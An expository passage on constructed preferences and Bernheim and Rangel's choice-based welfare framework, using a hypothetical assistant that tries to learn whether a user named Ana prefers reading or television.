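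### Preferences that form when someone asks

Another possibility is that Ana had no settled preference before the assistant asked. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic describe preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them while making a decision. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one of the products. The table gives the average maximum price for four of the products.

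| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

An irrelevant number strongly affected how much the students would pay, but not how they ranked the products. More than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices and that their first answer becomes a precedent. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for the average wine will then offer more than $25 for the rare wine. Her later answers are consistent with one another, which creates the illusion of stable preferences.

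Lack of experience does not seem to explain the effect, because it also appeared among people who had just experienced what they were pricing. In another experiment, 132 people listened to thirty seconds of an unpleasant sound. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. When they later stated how much they would need to be paid to hear such sounds, the averages were about 40 and 60 cents, respectively.

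A stable order with an arbitrary level only partly helps the assistant. It could learn that Ana prefers the choir to karaoke, but not whether either is worth an evening. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after a sample of it. In those cases, the assistant needs to know the sign of the person's value, positive or negative, but there is no prior sign to learn.

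On this view, Ana's habit of watching television and her praise of reading could each have begun with a fairly accidental first answer, which her later choices or reports then followed. Neither channel would then be inaccurate evidence of a hidden value. Precedent could also make the channels agree. If the assistant's first question led Ana to call herself a reader, and she began to book and choose reading to match, all her channels would favour reading even though she had no earlier preference for it. Regret could not be measured in the usual way, because there would be no true R, and the assistant would have to consider which preferences its questions were helping to create.

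The evidence concerns prices, short noises and similar judgements, so it doesn't show that all preferences are like this. The stable rankings also suggest that the students already had some preferences. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) reports that most researchers take the middle position that consumers construct their preferences when they are new to something. Ana has known both television and novels for years. But *Coherent Arbitrariness* found that further experience did not reduce the arbitrary part of people's valuations, so familiarity may not make her preferences less arbitrary.

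*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives constructed preferences and incommensurable values as separate reasons to doubt that reward functions can represent human values. Television may give Ana rest and novels may give her ideas, with no common scale for comparing the two. If so, assigning each a single number would impose a ranking that her values don't contain.

### Judging welfare without a utility function

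In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer economists a way to judge welfare when people's choices are inconsistent, without recovering a utility function. They argue that choices can guide a planner because they are choices, whether or not they reflect an underlying objective. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the advantage is that the planner avoids potentially unverifiable assumptions about what people's objectives are and how those objectives lead to choices.

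Their framework describes a choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that the planner does not count among the options. Examples are the time of the decision and which option is the default. Roughly, option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose Ana chooses her Tuesday evening activity either on Sunday, when she plans her week, or at eight o'clock on Tuesday.

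| Options | Her choice on Sunday | Her choice on Tuesday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, television, sorting receipts | Novel | Television |
| Novel, television | Novel | Television |
| Novel, sorting receipts | Novel | Novel |
| Television, sorting receipts | Television | Television |

She never sorts receipts when she could read or watch television, so both are unambiguously chosen over sorting receipts. Neither reading nor television is unambiguously chosen over the other. The assistant can therefore use the criterion to leave receipt sorting off her schedule, but not to choose between reading and television.

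Bernheim and Rangel show that P* never cycles, even when a person's choices do. If x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, someone offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would lose to another available option. They rule this out by assuming that people always choose something and that the planner takes guidance from choices among every finite set of options. They also prove that any criterion that makes finer distinctions than P* must sometimes overrule a choice.

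To get a verdict on television, the assistant would have to discard some of Ana's choices. It could discard Tuesday's, on the grounds that temptation distorts them, or Sunday's, on the grounds that people may appreciate rest properly only when they are tired. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a general version of this dispute and conclude that "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." Their framework lets a planner keep both sets of choices and accept the ambiguity. But they warn that including every conceivable choice situation might produce so many conflicts that choice would be nearly useless as a guide, and the planner would then have to leave some out.

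The criterion can also lead to overconfident conclusions. If Ana refuses the lake swim under every condition, it counts her refusal as a guide to her welfare, as Goldin and Reck's method would. The assistant could discard the choices she makes while dreading the water only if it had already decided that the dread is a bias. Total reversal does not arise, because the framework counts a choice in favour of the chosen option. This is a principle about how to treat people, and Bernheim and Rangel do not present it as a discovery about people's minds. Ana's remark that television is a waste of time does not count by itself in this framework, although it might give the assistant a reason to discard her Tuesday choices.
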